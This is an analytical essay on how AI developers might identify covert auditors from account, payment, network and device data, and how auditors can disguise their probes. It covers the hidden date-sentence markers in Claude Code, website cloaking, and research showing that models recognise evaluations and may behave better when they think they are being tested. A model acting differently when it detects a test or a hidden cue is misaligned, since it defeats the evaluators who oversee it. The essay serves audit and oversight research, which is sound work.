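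OpenAI's developer page *Cyber Safety* names GPT-5.2 as the fallback model. OpenAI expects the switch to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but says legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, may occasionally trigger it. People whose accounts the system had restricted could regain the stronger model by joining a programme that verifies their identity.

For a time, OpenAI rerouted some paying customers to a different model from the one they had requested because an automated system had flagged their accounts as suspicious, and nothing on the screen told them. API customers could see the name of the answering model in their request logs. A user on OpenAI's community forum, in the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quoted a notice in which the company said it planned to add notifications. OpenAI later added a message to a test version of its command-line tool and promised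 the rest within days.

Later versions are more open. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI tells users when a request needs extra checks, lets them choose a faster and weaker model instead, and says this control will not switch models without telling them. In the API, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an account that crosses certain thresholds temporarily loses access to the most cyber-capable models and gets an explicit error code. OpenAI also explained for GPT-5.5 that vetted security workers get fewer refusals, so two people who ask the same question may still get different answers because of their status.

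The score for GPT-5.6 also reflects an account's past requests. After many risky-looking requests, OpenAI may temporarily run the extra checks on everything the account sends to certain models, including questions unrelated to security or biology. It plans to share this status between its coding tool and ChatGPT. An auditor who starts with hacking questions could therefore change how the service handles the harmless questions that follow, even if no one has recognised the audit.

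All these measures have a declared purpose and some form of appeal, and none is designed to detect auditors. But they show that a large developer can keep an changing score for each account and alter the service based on it, even knowing that the score is often wrong. A company could use much the same system to score accounts for their resemblance to auditors, though it would need different signals and training examples.

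### Finding auditors to learn from

A reasonable objection to all this is that developers lack examples of known auditors. OpenAI can check its guesses about age against users who verify their age, but covert auditors do not identify themselves. Without known auditors, a developer cannot work out how common a signal is among them, and so cannot calculate a likelihood ratio.

Many auditors announce themselves to the platform. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) point out that current regulatory practice requires auditors to notify a platform in advance. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) expect an auditor to agree the number of queries with the platform beforehand. Each query sent through the declared channel then gives the platform a labelled example of what an auditor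 asks. These examples are an imperfect guide to covert audits, since a declared auditor has no reason to hide, but the same institution may well use similar questions and software for both.

Published audits can also help a developer recognize auditors. According to Godinot and colleagues, most published black-box audits of web platforms do not adapt their queries to the answers, so the full list of questions can exist before the first one is sent. If the auditors later print that list in an appendix, the developer can search its logs for those questions, find the accounts that sent them, and study everything else about those accounts. Publishing the list helps other researchers check the work, but it can also make the auditors' next set of accounts easier to find.

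Platforms can search for queries from public test sets in a similar way, although students and hobbyists use these sets too. Public test sets also reveal what answers the auditor expects. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a platform that knows the auditor's standard for plausible answers can always choose a set of answers that looks both fair and honest, provided any such set exists. They advise auditors to keep their reference data private. Their proof assumes that the platform can spot every audit query, which they describe as a worst case. Neither paper builds a detector or tests one on real traffic.

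A developer would not need many known auditor accounts to estimate how much more common a signal is among auditors than among ordinary users. It has millions of ordinary accounts, so it already knows how common the signal is among them, and only its frequency among auditors is uncertain. Suppose the developer has identified 20 past auditor accounts, and 12 of them show a signal found in 3% of ordinary accounts. Its best estimate is that the signal is 20 times as common among auditors, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13 to 26. Even the lower figure would make the signal well worth using.

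The more serious limit is that old examples may not resemble the next auditor. A classifier trained on academics in Paris might miss a consumer group in São Paulo, or a single journalist with an account she has used for years. A developer can partly make up for this by guessing, as Uber's employees did with cheap phones.

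## Account age, payment details and network addresses

A developer would already have most of the data it would need to find auditors, because it keeps that data to bill customers and stop fraud. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists each account holder's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history. It also lists the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), browser, time zone, device name and device identifiers. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* covers the same connection and device data. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* adds the user's internet provider and mobile network. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the version in force since 8 July 2026 still covers payment, device and connection data.

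The companies say they collect this data partly for security and fraud prevention. Their policies are evidence that they hold it, but not that either company has searched it for auditors.

### Sign-up dates, email addresses and plans

A recent sign-up date is weak evidence on its own that an account belongs to an auditor, since a popular service gains new customers every day. It becomes stronger evidence because auditors tend to open accounts shortly before testing. A team that receives funding in March may open 50 accounts in one week and start sending probes the next. If 80% of auditor accounts are less than a month old, against 4% of all accounts, new accounts are 20 times as common among auditors as among all users. Opening the accounts close together also helps the developer link them.

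Closing accounts after an audit does not necessarily erase their data. OpenAI removes deleted data from its systems within 30 days, but may keep some for longer to deal with fraud, meet legal duties or maintain its financial records. A team that opens new accounts for each audit should assume that payment records from the previous audit still exist.

The email address can reveal more than the sign-up date. A civil servant who signs up with a ministry address tells the developer where they work. OpenAI may also tell an employer that someone has opened an account with a work email address, so that the employer can add the account to a business subscription. The auditor's IT department could then learn about a covert test.

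An account's subscription plan indicates what kind of customer holds it. An auditor might buy the most expensive plan for every account to avoid usage limits. If only 2% of customers have that plan, it would be 50 times as common among the auditor's accounts. The audit would also be testing a product that most people don't use. OpenAI, for instance, shows personalised ads on its Free and Go plans, so a sample from the top plan cannot show how ads and answers appear together.

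### Cards and billing addresses

Accounts paid for with the same card can be linked. Stripe, which processes card payments for other businesses, gives each card number a "fingerprint" and suggests using it to check whether two customers have the same card. It also reports whether a card is credit, debit or prepaid. If an institution paid for 40 accounts with one card, a developer that used such a service and recognised one of the accounts could find the other 39 with a simple search.

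Several accounts can share a card for innocent reasons, since a parent may pay for three children or a small firm for ten employees. But 40 personal subscriptions on one card are odd, because an organisation of that size would usually buy a business plan. If each tester has a separate card from the same corporate scheme, the card numbers no longer match, but the cards may still have the same issuer and billing address.

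How much a developer learns about a card's issuer depends on its payment processor. Square can pass on the first six digits of the card number, which identify the bank. Stripe has a field for the issuer's number but describes it as internal and not typically available to merchants. Some companies could therefore look for cards from particular issuers, as Uber did with police credit unions, but others may never receive the detail they would need. A developer can interpret a billing address at a university or a regulator without knowing the card's issuer.

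The straightforward remedy is for real account holders to pay with their own cards and claim the money back from the institution. This creates more work for its finance office, but the reimbursement appears only in its books.

### Networks and time zones

Internet providers, universities and cloud companies hold IP addresses in blocks, and public registers list the holder of each block. A developer that looks up an address may therefore learn that a request came from a particular university, even if the account is in an individual's name.

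An address block reveals less about an account when many ordinary users share it. In the earlier example, the service has 100 auditors and 10 million ordinary users. If 60 of the auditors connect through a large university where 20,000 students and staff also use the service, an auditor is 300 times as likely as an ordinary user to connect from there. Even so, only about 1 in 330 accounts at the university belongs to an auditor. But if a regulator's office has 20 auditor accounts and 40 ordinary ones, a third of the accounts on its network belong to auditors, and the developer would lose almost nothing by giving all 60 a clean model.

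Much of the software that calls an AI model through an API runs on rented servers, so API traffic from a data centre is ordinary. People who type into a chat website usually connect from home, work or a phone, so an audit script that would look normal on the API can look strange if it uses the chat site from the same server. It may also break the site's terms on automated use.

An IP address can also change answers for reasons unrelated to auditing. OpenAI uses a device's general location to make some responses more accurate. According to Anthropic's help article *Does Claude use my location* (archived October 2025), users can turn off the use of location to improve features such as web search. They cannot stop Anthropic from using IP addresses and other signals to infer their country or region, which it needs to do to enforce its terms and prevent abuse. Testers in Lyon and Leeds may therefore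 get different answers to the same question even if the service has not identified them as auditors, so auditors need to record where they collected each answer.

The device's time zone setting gives a rough check on the address. If the connection and the billing address are both in Ohio but the device is set to Brussels time, the holder may be travelling, or someone in Brussels may be operating the account. Audits that recruit account holders in several countries but run all the accounts from headquarters risk this mismatch. Each account's billing record would look plausible, but every device would report headquarters' time zone. The mismatch does not arise if the holders send the queries themselves from where they live.

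### Devices and browsers

A browser reveals many small facts about the machine it runs on. *A Whole New World*, a 2025 paper on how websites might single out AI agents, lists the browser's version, installed fonts, screen resolution, plugins and language settings. The paper explains that this combination, called a browser fingerprint, can be distinctive enough to tell users apart without cookies.

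Institutional computers make auditor accounts easier to link because IT departments set them up alike. Twenty laptops with the same fonts, browser version and screen size look like one machine used by 20 customers, or like 20 machines from one office. Device names may follow a pattern that includes the department, and OpenAI lists them among the data it collects. If a user chooses to connect their phone contacts, OpenAI checks which of those people also use its services, so one tester's address book could link the rest of the team.

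The fingerprint of a common phone with factory settings reveals little about its owner. A researcher's laptop with unusual fonts and several testing plugins may have a unique fingerprint, but that alone does not mark its owner as an auditor. The fingerprint becomes dangerous when it appears on several accounts, or on an account that the developer has already identified.

All these details come from ordinary web traffic, which an auditor can inspect. Software that users install from a developer is harder to check, because it can read more of the computer and record the results where few people would look.

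### The hidden markers in Claude Code

On 30 June 2026 a Reddit user called LegitMichel777 revealed that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had for about three months been hiding information about users' connections in its requests to Anthropic's models. Claude Code runs on a programmer's own computer, where it can read files and run commands. Each request it sends includes a system prompt, which contains a sentence giving the date. The program sometimes changed the punctuation of that sentence to record facts about the user's connection. This is a form of steganography, which means hiding information inside something that looks ordinary.

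The check applied only when a user had set the program to send its requests somewhere other than Anthropic's own address, which most people use. Some use a custom address, such as a company gateway that logs employees' requests or a reseller that passes requests on. Schmalbach (2026), who examined the code, reports in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* that the program compared the custom address with a list of 147 internet domains, which included Chinese technology companies and unofficial sellers of access to Claude. It also looked for 11 keywords, most of them names associated with Chinese AI developers, and checked whether the computer's clock was set to Shanghai or Urumqi time.

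The date sentence encoded the results. The apostrophe in "Today's" took one of four forms, depending on whether the address matched the domain list, the keywords, both or neither. The date had slashes instead of hyphens if the computer was on Chinese time. This gave eight possible combinations, or three bits of information. The variants look nearly identical on a screen, but a computer stores them as different characters.

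Anthropic had also disguised the lists so that a simple text search of the program would not find them. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026) reports that the release notes for version 2.1.91, published on 2 April, did not mention the check. Schmalbach found plain date text in version 2.1.90 and the new code in 2.1.91, which supports 2 April as the date the check began. He also found that the code did not look up the user's public IP address or search the computer for VPN software.

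LegitMichel777 made the discovery partly by luck, while searching the program for a way to restore a disabled feature, according to Clubic's *Du code secret et des marqueurs cachés, voilà comment Anthropic protège Claude* (2026). A developer who writes as Thereallo independently published the same findings that day in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (2026). Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* (2026) reports that the security researcher Adnane Khan also confirmed the behaviour in three versions. Because all three read the same code and agreed on it, the mechanism is not in serious doubt.

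Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, called it "an experiment we launched in March". He said it was meant to stop unauthorised resellers from abusing accounts and to protect against distillation, meaning here the training of a rival model on Claude's answers without permission. He added that his team had since introduced stronger protections and had been meaning to remove this one. According to TAG24's *Chinese regulator warns of "security backdoor"*, Anthropic told the news agency AFP that checking the time zone and the route of a request was a standard way to detect fraud and abuse.

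Anthropic does have a problem with distillation. According to Agentpedia, it said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which many legitimate customers must exceed, so information about the route a request takes would help identify such accounts. This doesn't explain why Anthropic hid the information, though. Schmalbach and Thereallo both accept the purpose but object to the secrecy, since Anthropic could have documented the check or sent the result in a labelled field.

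Anthropic removed the code in version 2.1.197, early on 1 July, but left the removal out of its public list of changes. A week later, Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) found that the company had still not published a detailed account of what happened. By then Alibaba had told its employees to stop using the tool. On 8 July a vulnerability database run by China's industry ministry published a warning about a "backdoor" that could send users' locations and identity-related identifiers to remote servers, as Business Standard's *China asks users to update Claude Code over 'backdoor' security risk* (2026) reports. The published code did much less than the warning suggested. It encoded a time zone and two yes-or-no matches, and it gave nobody remote control of a computer.

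Schmalbach did not capture live traffic, so he does not claim that every marker reached Anthropic. A reseller's server would have received the altered sentence first and might not have passed it on. The case establishes that a developer collected a hidden signal. Auditors also fear that a developer would use such a signal to answer them differently, but the researchers did not find that marked requests got different answers.

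Auditors could easily have been affected. Thereallo notes that research setups and internal gateways use custom addresses, and an auditor may well route requests through a gateway to keep a complete log. The apostrophe would have stayed unchanged if the gateway's name matched neither list, so most auditors in Europe or America would probably have gone unmarked, but an auditor who was testing a reseller on the list or working from Shanghai would have been marked.

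Because the marker was in the system prompt, the model received it as input, which is not usually true of account records. A model could in principle learn to behave differently when a certain apostrophe appears. There is no sign that Anthropic trained Claude to do so, but an undisclosed cue about the user's surroundings is the kind of trigger that a conditional loyalty would need.

Malwarebytes advises organisations to record the exact version of each AI client they use and to capture full requests in a test environment, looking for unexpected characters. This is sensible for an audit because Claude Code 2.1.90 and 2.1.91 could send different prompts for the same typed question, and an auditor whose copy updated itself during a study would not have known. Inspecting the requests can reveal what the client sends, but not what the developer's servers infer from it.

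### How websites recognise security crawlers

Website operators have a longer record of using network and browser signals to recognise inspectors. Search engines and security companies use crawlers, programs that visit pages automatically, partly to find scams and malicious software. Some sites recognise the crawlers and show them harmless pages while showing ordinary visitors the scam, a practice called cloaking.

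*The Chameleon Attack* (2020) summarises work by Wang and Savage, who distinguished four ways a site can treat visitors differently. The site can go by the visitor's IP address or by the user agent, a line of text that identifies the browser or crawler. It can use a script in the page to redirect some visitors elsewhere. It can also vary the page by when a visitor comes, for instance by showing one version on a first visit and another on a return.

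*Cloaker Catcher* (2017) describes IP cloaking as more work than the other methods but more effective. Scammers kept lists of addresses belonging to crawlers and security companies, and served benign pages to visitors from those addresses. Crawler addresses were easy to find online, and some commercial tools updated the lists regularly. Sites usually combined several methods, which made the cloaking very hard to detect. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes cloaking systems that use machine learning to separate people from security bots, and considers how a site might show AI agents a page that no human visitor sees.

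Researchers responded by visiting each page with different browsing profiles and comparing the results. Early systems looked for differences in the chain of redirects. Invernizzi and colleagues later built a classifier that compared the content two or more profiles received, looking for deviations that suggested a split view. Flagging every difference would raise too many false alarms, since news pages and advertisements change between visits for innocent reasons. AI answers vary even more, because a model may word its reply differently each time.

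The comparison fails if the site recognises every profile the researchers use, so at least one profile has to pass for an ordinary visitor's.

Recognising an auditor is in some ways harder than recognising a crawler. Crawlers are software, they visit huge numbers of pages, and many come from a few well-known companies. A person who asks a chatbot 30 questions over a month shares none of those features. But a website often has only a visitor's connection and browser details, whereas an AI developer also has a name, a payment history and months of conversations. Cloaking can also depend on repeat visits, so a researcher who visits each site once sees only what new visitors see. An auditor who uses only new accounts likewise learns only what new customers receive.

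### Whose accounts to use

Auditors who want established accounts can use their own, recruit other users, or work with organisations that are already customers.

Long-held accounts in the auditors' true names are the cheapest and quickest to use. The holders know what they are agreeing to, and nobody has to share a password or pretend to be someone else. But a team of ten people has only about ten such accounts, and the holders are likely to be alike in education, work and location. A developer can easily identify some of them by searching the web for the names of people who have published audits, much as Uber's staff looked up suspected inspectors on social media. An account may also contain years of test questions that reveal its holder as an auditor. These accounts suit a pilot study, or an audit by people with no public record in the field, better than a large survey.

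Recruited users can supply many more accounts, with a realistic mixture of cards, devices, home connections and past conversations. They should send the queries themselves, because sharing their passwords might break the developer's rules, and a login from the auditor's office would add the network signal that recruitment was meant to avoid. The auditor does not need their other conversations, which may include medical or family matters. A record of each probe, its answer, the time and the model's displayed name is usually enough.

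Before consenting, recruits should know that probes stay in their history and may influence later answers, and that a batch of questions about hacking or drugs could lead to restrictions on an account they rely on for work. They should also be able to refuse particular questions. The auditor has to read the terms of service for each plan, because breaking them gives the developer a legitimate reason to close the accounts, regardless of whether it suspects an audit.

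People are less consistent than scripts, and some will correct a probe's spelling, choose the wrong model or miss a day. Sending the same probe through several people makes these mistakes easier to spot but raises the cost, because each person must be recruited, trained and paid. Recruits may also mention the study in public. If each of 200 people has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 87%. An audit that uses recruits should therefore not require every recruit to know every probe.

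An organisation that is already a customer, such as a hospital or a law firm, has large volumes of real, automated API traffic, which the other two groups lack. An audit can therefore collect many answers through software without a data centre address looking out of place. Most of the effort goes into persuading the organisation to take part and agreeing on legal terms. Its contract with the developer may restrict testing or the publication of results, and OpenAI's public privacy policy does not cover the content that business customers send through its API. Administrators of ChatGPT business accounts can read what employees write, but employees have their own interests, so management's permission is not the same as permission from the person whose account it is.

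Answers collected this way apply to that organisation's own arrangement with the developer, including its system prompt and any special safeguards, so they are weak evidence of what a student using the free app would see. Relying on a few organisations also makes an audit fragile, because recognising one could spoil a large share of the sample, much as tagging one busy account did in Portland.

Recruited users give the best evidence about a consumer chatbot, while organisations are the best source for a model that businesses reach through an API. If the budget allows both, each can be used to check the other, because they have different weaknesses.

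### Keeping 200 accounts for a year

An auditor who cannot find enough established accounts may ask people to open new ones and use them for a year before the audit begins. Some accounts will drop out during that year because their holders lose interest, change jobs, cancel a subscription or have an account restricted.

If 3% of the remaining accounts drop out each month, 97% survive each month and 0.97 multiplied by itself 12 times, or about 69.4%, survive the year. An auditor who starts with 200 accounts will have about 139 left. To finish with 200, the auditor needs:

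200 / 0.97¹² ≈ 288.3

At an assumed rate of 3% a month, the auditor would need to start with 289 accounts. That number would be 226 at 1% a month and 371 at 5%.

Even if the 3% figure is right, 289 accounts will yield 200 only on average. If losses are independent, the auditor has little more than an even chance of reaching 200, and starting with 307 accounts raises that chance to about 95%. At $20 a month for each surviving account, the original 289 would cost about $59,000 in subscriptions before the first probe, plus any payments to the holders. There is a strong case for recruiting existing customers, because people who have already used the service for a year cost much less and can start at once.

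Account losses may not be random. The remaining accounts will be the ones the developer found least suspicious if it restricts those that resemble an auditor's, or will belong to people with more time if busy people leave first. The auditor should record why each account dropped out and compare the early leavers with those who stayed. Several accounts closing on the same day would also be a sign that something links them.

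An account's age adds little if the account has been idle. If it is silent for 11 months and then asks 40 questions in a week, its history will still look odd. The holders have to use the service for their own purposes throughout the year, which is tedious for people who are only paid to have an account but easy for those who wanted one anyway. Buying old accounts from strangers is no substitute, because the records would carry someone else's identity and developers are already trying to catch resellers.

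### What an older account remembers

A year of real use makes an account more realistic, but it may also change the answers it receives. OpenAI lets users choose whether ChatGPT remembers details between chats to personalise its responses. A user who has spent months discussing vegetarian cooking may get restaurant suggestions that a new user would not. Auditors testing whether the model favours a certain company could mistake the effect of a remembered purchase from that company for favouritism.

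A difference between old and new accounts can have several causes. Suppose the model recommends a company in 12% of answers on old accounts and 5% on new ones. The cause could be memory or some other rule that depends on an account's age, or the developer may have recognised the new accounts and given them a model that favours the company less. Asking the same questions on the old accounts with memory turned off helps the auditor narrow this down. If the rate falls to 5%, memory explains the gap, but if it stays at 12%, something else does.

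This test relies on the memory switch doing what the developer says it does. Turning memory off also makes the accounts slightly less typical if most customers leave it on. An audit of what customers receive needs the answers with memory on, because personalisation is part of the service. The answers with memory off better show whether a preference comes from the model or from the user's history.

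If a service stores information about a user between conversations, earlier probes can also affect the answers to later ones. After ten questions about whether a chatbot is politically biased, the service may have stored that the user is interested in political bias, and answer the eleventh accordingly. Auditors can spread this effect across the probes by having each account send them in a different random order, and can reduce it further by sending only one or two sensitive probes from each account.

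An auditor's own long-held account may reveal the auditor's profession to the model. If the auditor once asked for help with a report on testing AI systems, the service may have saved their profession as a memory, which the model could read before answering the first probe. This could affect the result even if the developer has not recognised the account. OpenAI lets users view and delete individual saved memories, so a tester can check for such a note before the audit and record what they find. However, deleting the note makes the account a little less like the one the tester had been using.

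## Making queries look like ordinary use

An auditor's queries can give them away even when the account has a long history and uses the holder's own payment card and a home internet connection. Few customers ask a chatbot 40 unrelated yes-or-no questions about politicians. Such queries can help the developer recognise the auditor, and the model may also detect the test. Auditors therefore want queries that read like requests from people who need the answers, but these are harder to compare and may fail to elicit the behaviour the audit is looking for.

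### What gives a probe away

Questions copied from a published test are the surest sign of an auditor. The developer can find them in its logs or prepare for them in advance, as Meta did with regulators' likely search terms. Models can also recognise published questions. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reviews a public case in which a model recognised BrowseComp, a published test of web browsing, and exploited that knowledge.

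Auditors like templates because changing one word at a time shows how that word affects the response. But if an account sends 50 messages that differ only in a politician's name, anyone who reads them together will see the pattern. Sending only one version from each account helps, although the developer may still find the template by comparing accounts. Templates are normal on an API, since a company that sorts its email with a model sends the same instructions thousands of times.

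Auditors also tend not to follow up. They ask a question, record the answer and leave, whereas someone who wanted a usable cover letter would ask for changes. One short chat is weak evidence of an audit, because many people ask a single question and leave. An account looks more suspicious if it raises a dozen contentious subjects without following up on any, particularly if its holder previously used the service for recipes.

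Adding turns won't make up for a badly worded first message, judging by research on public collections of chatbot conversations. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained classifiers to tell which of three collections a conversation came from, with the assistant's replies hidden. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. A classifier given only the number of turns and the user's word count was right 38.8% of the time, while one given only the user's first message was right 68.8% of the time. These figures suggest that wording reveals much more than length, but none of the collections was an audit, so they don't show how easily a classifier would detect one.

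### Recognition by the model itself

A model can detect that it is being tested without any account data, which is known as evaluation awareness. It can recognise a test question as easily when a recruit sends it from their phone as when a regulator sends it through a declared channel.

A model may have learned in training to behave differently when a conversation resembles a test, even if nobody at the company intended it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that current models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

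### How well models recognise tests

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether nine leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. It scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best model reached 0.83 overall, against 0.92 for a simple human baseline. Scores were higher, up to 0.95, on transcripts of models carrying out tasks with software tools.

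Newer models are better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Models respond differently to different ways of asking, so the researchers chose up to five questions that worked well for each model. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company scored highest. The transcripts differ from those of 2025, so the 0.89 can't be compared directly with the earlier human score.

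These scores probably overstate what a model detects in normal use, because the researchers asked it directly. They also depend partly on the assistant's replies, which the auditor does not write. In real conversations, the identity of the model that wrote those replies explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, and every judge rated conversations with Claude as more like real use.

OpenAI researchers had a large sample of real traffic, which outsiders lack. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, removed identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a user's message. A model then wrote the next answer, so the test consisted almost entirely of real use.

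The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify these simulated conversations, unaltered real ones, and transcripts from traditional tests as either tests or real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the traditional tests as tests, depending on the type, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests were mostly people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

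GPT-5.2 also identified tests without being asked. In two groups of alignment tests, 1.2% and 26.8% of samples included reasoning that it was under evaluation, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. For the simulated conversations, this rate and the other measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real traffic, which is good evidence that real user messages remove most of the cues. However, outsiders cannot repeat the study because OpenAI ran it on its own models and private data.

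A developer could run such a detector over its logs to look for auditors. If an audit's probes look like traditional tests, the detector flags about 99% of them and 5.38% of ordinary conversations, a likelihood ratio of about 18. In the earlier example with 100 auditors among 10 million customers, one flagged conversation would raise the chance that an account belongs to an auditor from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 5,400. Each further flag would raise that chance by a factor of less than 18, because an ordinary user who is flagged once, such as a student sending a homework question, will probably send similar questions again.

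A model that behaved impeccably whenever a conversation looked like a test would change its usual behavior in only about 1 in 20 ordinary conversations.

### Borrowing real conversations

Outsiders can find real messages in public collections. The best known is WildChat, whose creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 to people who agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. To test whether WildChat could stand in for OpenAI's private data, Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5-series models each answer 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of various kinds of misbehaviour with those in real use. Estimates from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, against 1.75 for those from recent ChatGPT traffic. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less.

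WildChat is a useful guide to what people ask, but copying its messages is risky because developers can search their own logs for them as easily as for published test questions. Some messages also refer to events or software from 2023 and would look odd coming from a customer today. An auditor using a chat subscription also cannot insert the old assistant's replies, so the second message in a borrowed conversation may complain about a mistake the current model never made.

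Suh and Chang's results suggest that an auditor can't avoid this just by writing new questions with the same mixture of topics as WildChat. Their classifier could tell WildChat from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a free chatbot demonstration and a site for comparing models, with 78.7% accuracy. When they selected conversations so that the two samples matched in topic, purpose, type of follow-up, number of turns and length, accuracy fell only to 74.9%.

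With equal numbers of conversations from each source, an accuracy of 74.9% means that the true-positive rate exceeds the false-positive rate by 2 × 0.749 − 1, so the total variation distance between the sources for a single conversation is at least about 0.5. The sources differed this much even though both collections came from real people and the samples matched on every feature the researchers had listed. The gap between an audit and a service's actual traffic could be smaller or larger, but matching topics is poor evidence that it is small.

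### Letting recruits use their own words

Recruited account holders can write probes that fit their own histories. A landlord can ask about tenancy law and a nurse about shift patterns, each with their usual spelling and politeness. The auditor gives each person a goal, such as finding out which pension provider the service would recommend, and lets them choose the words. They can also wait until the subject would naturally come up, and reply to the first answer as they normally would.

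People who write for pay do not necessarily write like customers. Suh and Chang's classifier compared seven collections of conversations and most easily recognised HH-RLHF, in which paid workers talked to Anthropic's early assistants under instructions. It identified 86% of those conversations, compared with 14% expected by chance. Payment is only one possible reason, because the instructions, subjects and assistants also differed from those in the other collections. Still, a recruit who pastes sentences from a list is closer to those workers than to a customer, so auditors should specify as little as they can. A probe about favouritism may need to name two companies and ask for a choice between them, but the recruit can choose everything else.

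With this freedom, a recruit might leave out one of the company names, or bias the answer by writing "I've heard bad things about this firm." Before seeing the answers, the auditor needs to decide which departures from the instructions will exclude a conversation.

### Simulating users with a language model

Language models can write thousands of messages cheaply, but they tend to write like assistants. *TRACER* (2026) reports an experiment in which people read two dialogues, one by a real user and one by a simulated user with the same profile, and tried to pick the real one. They were right more than 98% of the time when a general-purpose model played the user. These simulators made almost none of the small mistakes people make, and they structured their messages too neatly.

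Simulated users also give information at a different pace. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) compares 998 real WildChat messages with versions reconstructed by a language model. A separate model scored how much each message sounded like a user's, and the real ones averaged 4.07, compared with 2.94 for the reconstructions. The largest gap was in information pacing, or how much a user reveals at a time. For example, a simulated customer might state their budget, dates and dietary needs in one paragraph, while a real one might mention a nut allergy only after seeing restaurant suggestions.

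Simulated users can also differ from real users in how they reply to the assistant's answers. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined what people do when an assistant challenges or endorses their opinion. Real users who replied pushed back 20.5% of the time after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. One simulator based on a GPT model pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its pushback depended instead on whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, it disputed 21% of correct positions and 49% of incorrect ones, compared with 19% and 24% for real users. Another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude responded to challenges and endorsements much as real users did, so auditors have to test the simulator they plan to use.

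Special training can remove the signs that people notice. The simulator developed in *TRACER* has only about 7 billion parameters, but annotators who saw two dialogues at a time picked out the real user 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. But a developer could run a classifier over thousands of dialogues to find recurring phrases or habits. Suh and Chang trained simulators on different collections and gave them the same goals and the same assistant to talk to. A classifier could still tell, well above chance, which collection each simulator had learned from.

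Lack of variety is a particular danger when one simulator writes for many accounts. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), this lack makes synthetic responses easy to distinguish from real ones. The paper also raises the possibility that a chat model will learn on its own to tell simulated users from real ones and improve its behaviour only for the simulated ones.

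A simulated user can be useful to auditors even if it wouldn't pass as a person. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), simulators with detailed user profiles rated AI assistants on mathematics tutoring and document writing, and their ratings had a correlation of about 0.7 with people's. Auditors can use a simulator to rehearse a long task on a model they run themselves and find where the conversation breaks down. Real account holders can then carry out the task in their own words. Auditors should not rehearse on the service under audit, because that would leave drafts of the probes in the developer's logs before the audit began.

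### Why automatic cover queries failed to hide web searches

Even a well-written probe may stand out if the account sends nothing else. An auditor could use software to send ordinary queries, called cover queries, alongside the probes. People concerned about privacy tried much the same thing with search engines. *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, by Peddinti and Saxena, describes software on the user's computer that hides real searches among false ones without the search engine's cooperation.

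A well-known example was TrackMeNot, a browser extension that its developers released in 2006, after the internet company AOL had published the search histories of about 650,000 people. TrackMeNot started with phrases from news feeds and lists of popular searches, sent about ten searches an hour by default, and replaced old phrases with new ones from the results pages. It could also send a burst of false searches whenever the user made a real one, and it simulated clicks on results. The developers presented a new design in *TrackMeNot* (2011) and said that the methods then used to detect automated searches did not work on it.

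By looking for searches that belonged together, a search engine could pick out a user's real searches without proving that TrackMeNot was running. Al-Rfou', Jannen and Patwardhan (2012), in *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all*, ran the extension on three users' computers, measured how closely each pair of searches was related in meaning, and sorted the searches into clusters. They guessed that the largest cluster held the real searches. Real searches are often related, as when a person planning a holiday looks up flights, then hotels, then the weather, whereas TrackMeNot picked each phrase at random from a list of 100 to 200.

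In two sets of 79 and 131 searches, every search in the largest cluster was real, although those clusters held only five and ten searches. The share of real searches in the largest cluster was 86.7% in a set of 305 searches, but only 12.5% in a set of 600, because by then TrackMeNot had sent enough related phrases to form clusters of its own. At best, the method found a quarter of the real searches. The experiment shows that TrackMeNot left some real searches exposed over short periods, but it doesn't show that a search engine could recover a whole history this way.

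In *Web Privacy*, Houssiau et al. cite a review by Balsa and colleagues that found flaws in every search obfuscator it examined. They add that some developers, including TrackMeNot's, said they aimed more to protest data collection than to protect privacy robustly. *OB-WSPES*, which tests five hiding methods against ten attacks on the AOL data, reports that sending more false searches does not necessarily improve privacy.

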